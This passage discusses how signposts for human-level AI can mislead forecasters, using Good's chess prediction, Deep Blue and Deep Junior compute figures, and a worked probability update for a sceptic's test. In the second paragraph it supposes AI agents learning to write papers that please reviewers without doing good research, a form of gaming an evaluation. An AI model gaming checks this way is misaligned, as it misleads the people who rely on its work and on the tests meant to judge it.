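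Even a signpost with a date can mislead. When Good took grandmaster chess as a sign that ultra-intelligent machines were close, he was in effect assuming that a machine would probably need something like general intelligence to play that well. But programs reached that level by searching through huge numbers of positions. Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions a second in 1997, and by 2003 Deep Junior needed only a hundredth of that to play at the same level. The improvement was very large but almost entirely limited to chess. MIRI asks how obvious Good's mistake would have been in 1976. It probably would not have been very obvious.

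Before relying on a signpost, a forecaster should look for ways that AI could reach it while human-level AI was still far off. In the sceptic's test, for example, agents might learn to write papers that please reviewers without doing good research. If she thinks this is fairly likely, she should raise the last of her three probabilities from 10% to 30%. Success on the test would then raise her estimate for 2100 from 20% to only 32%.
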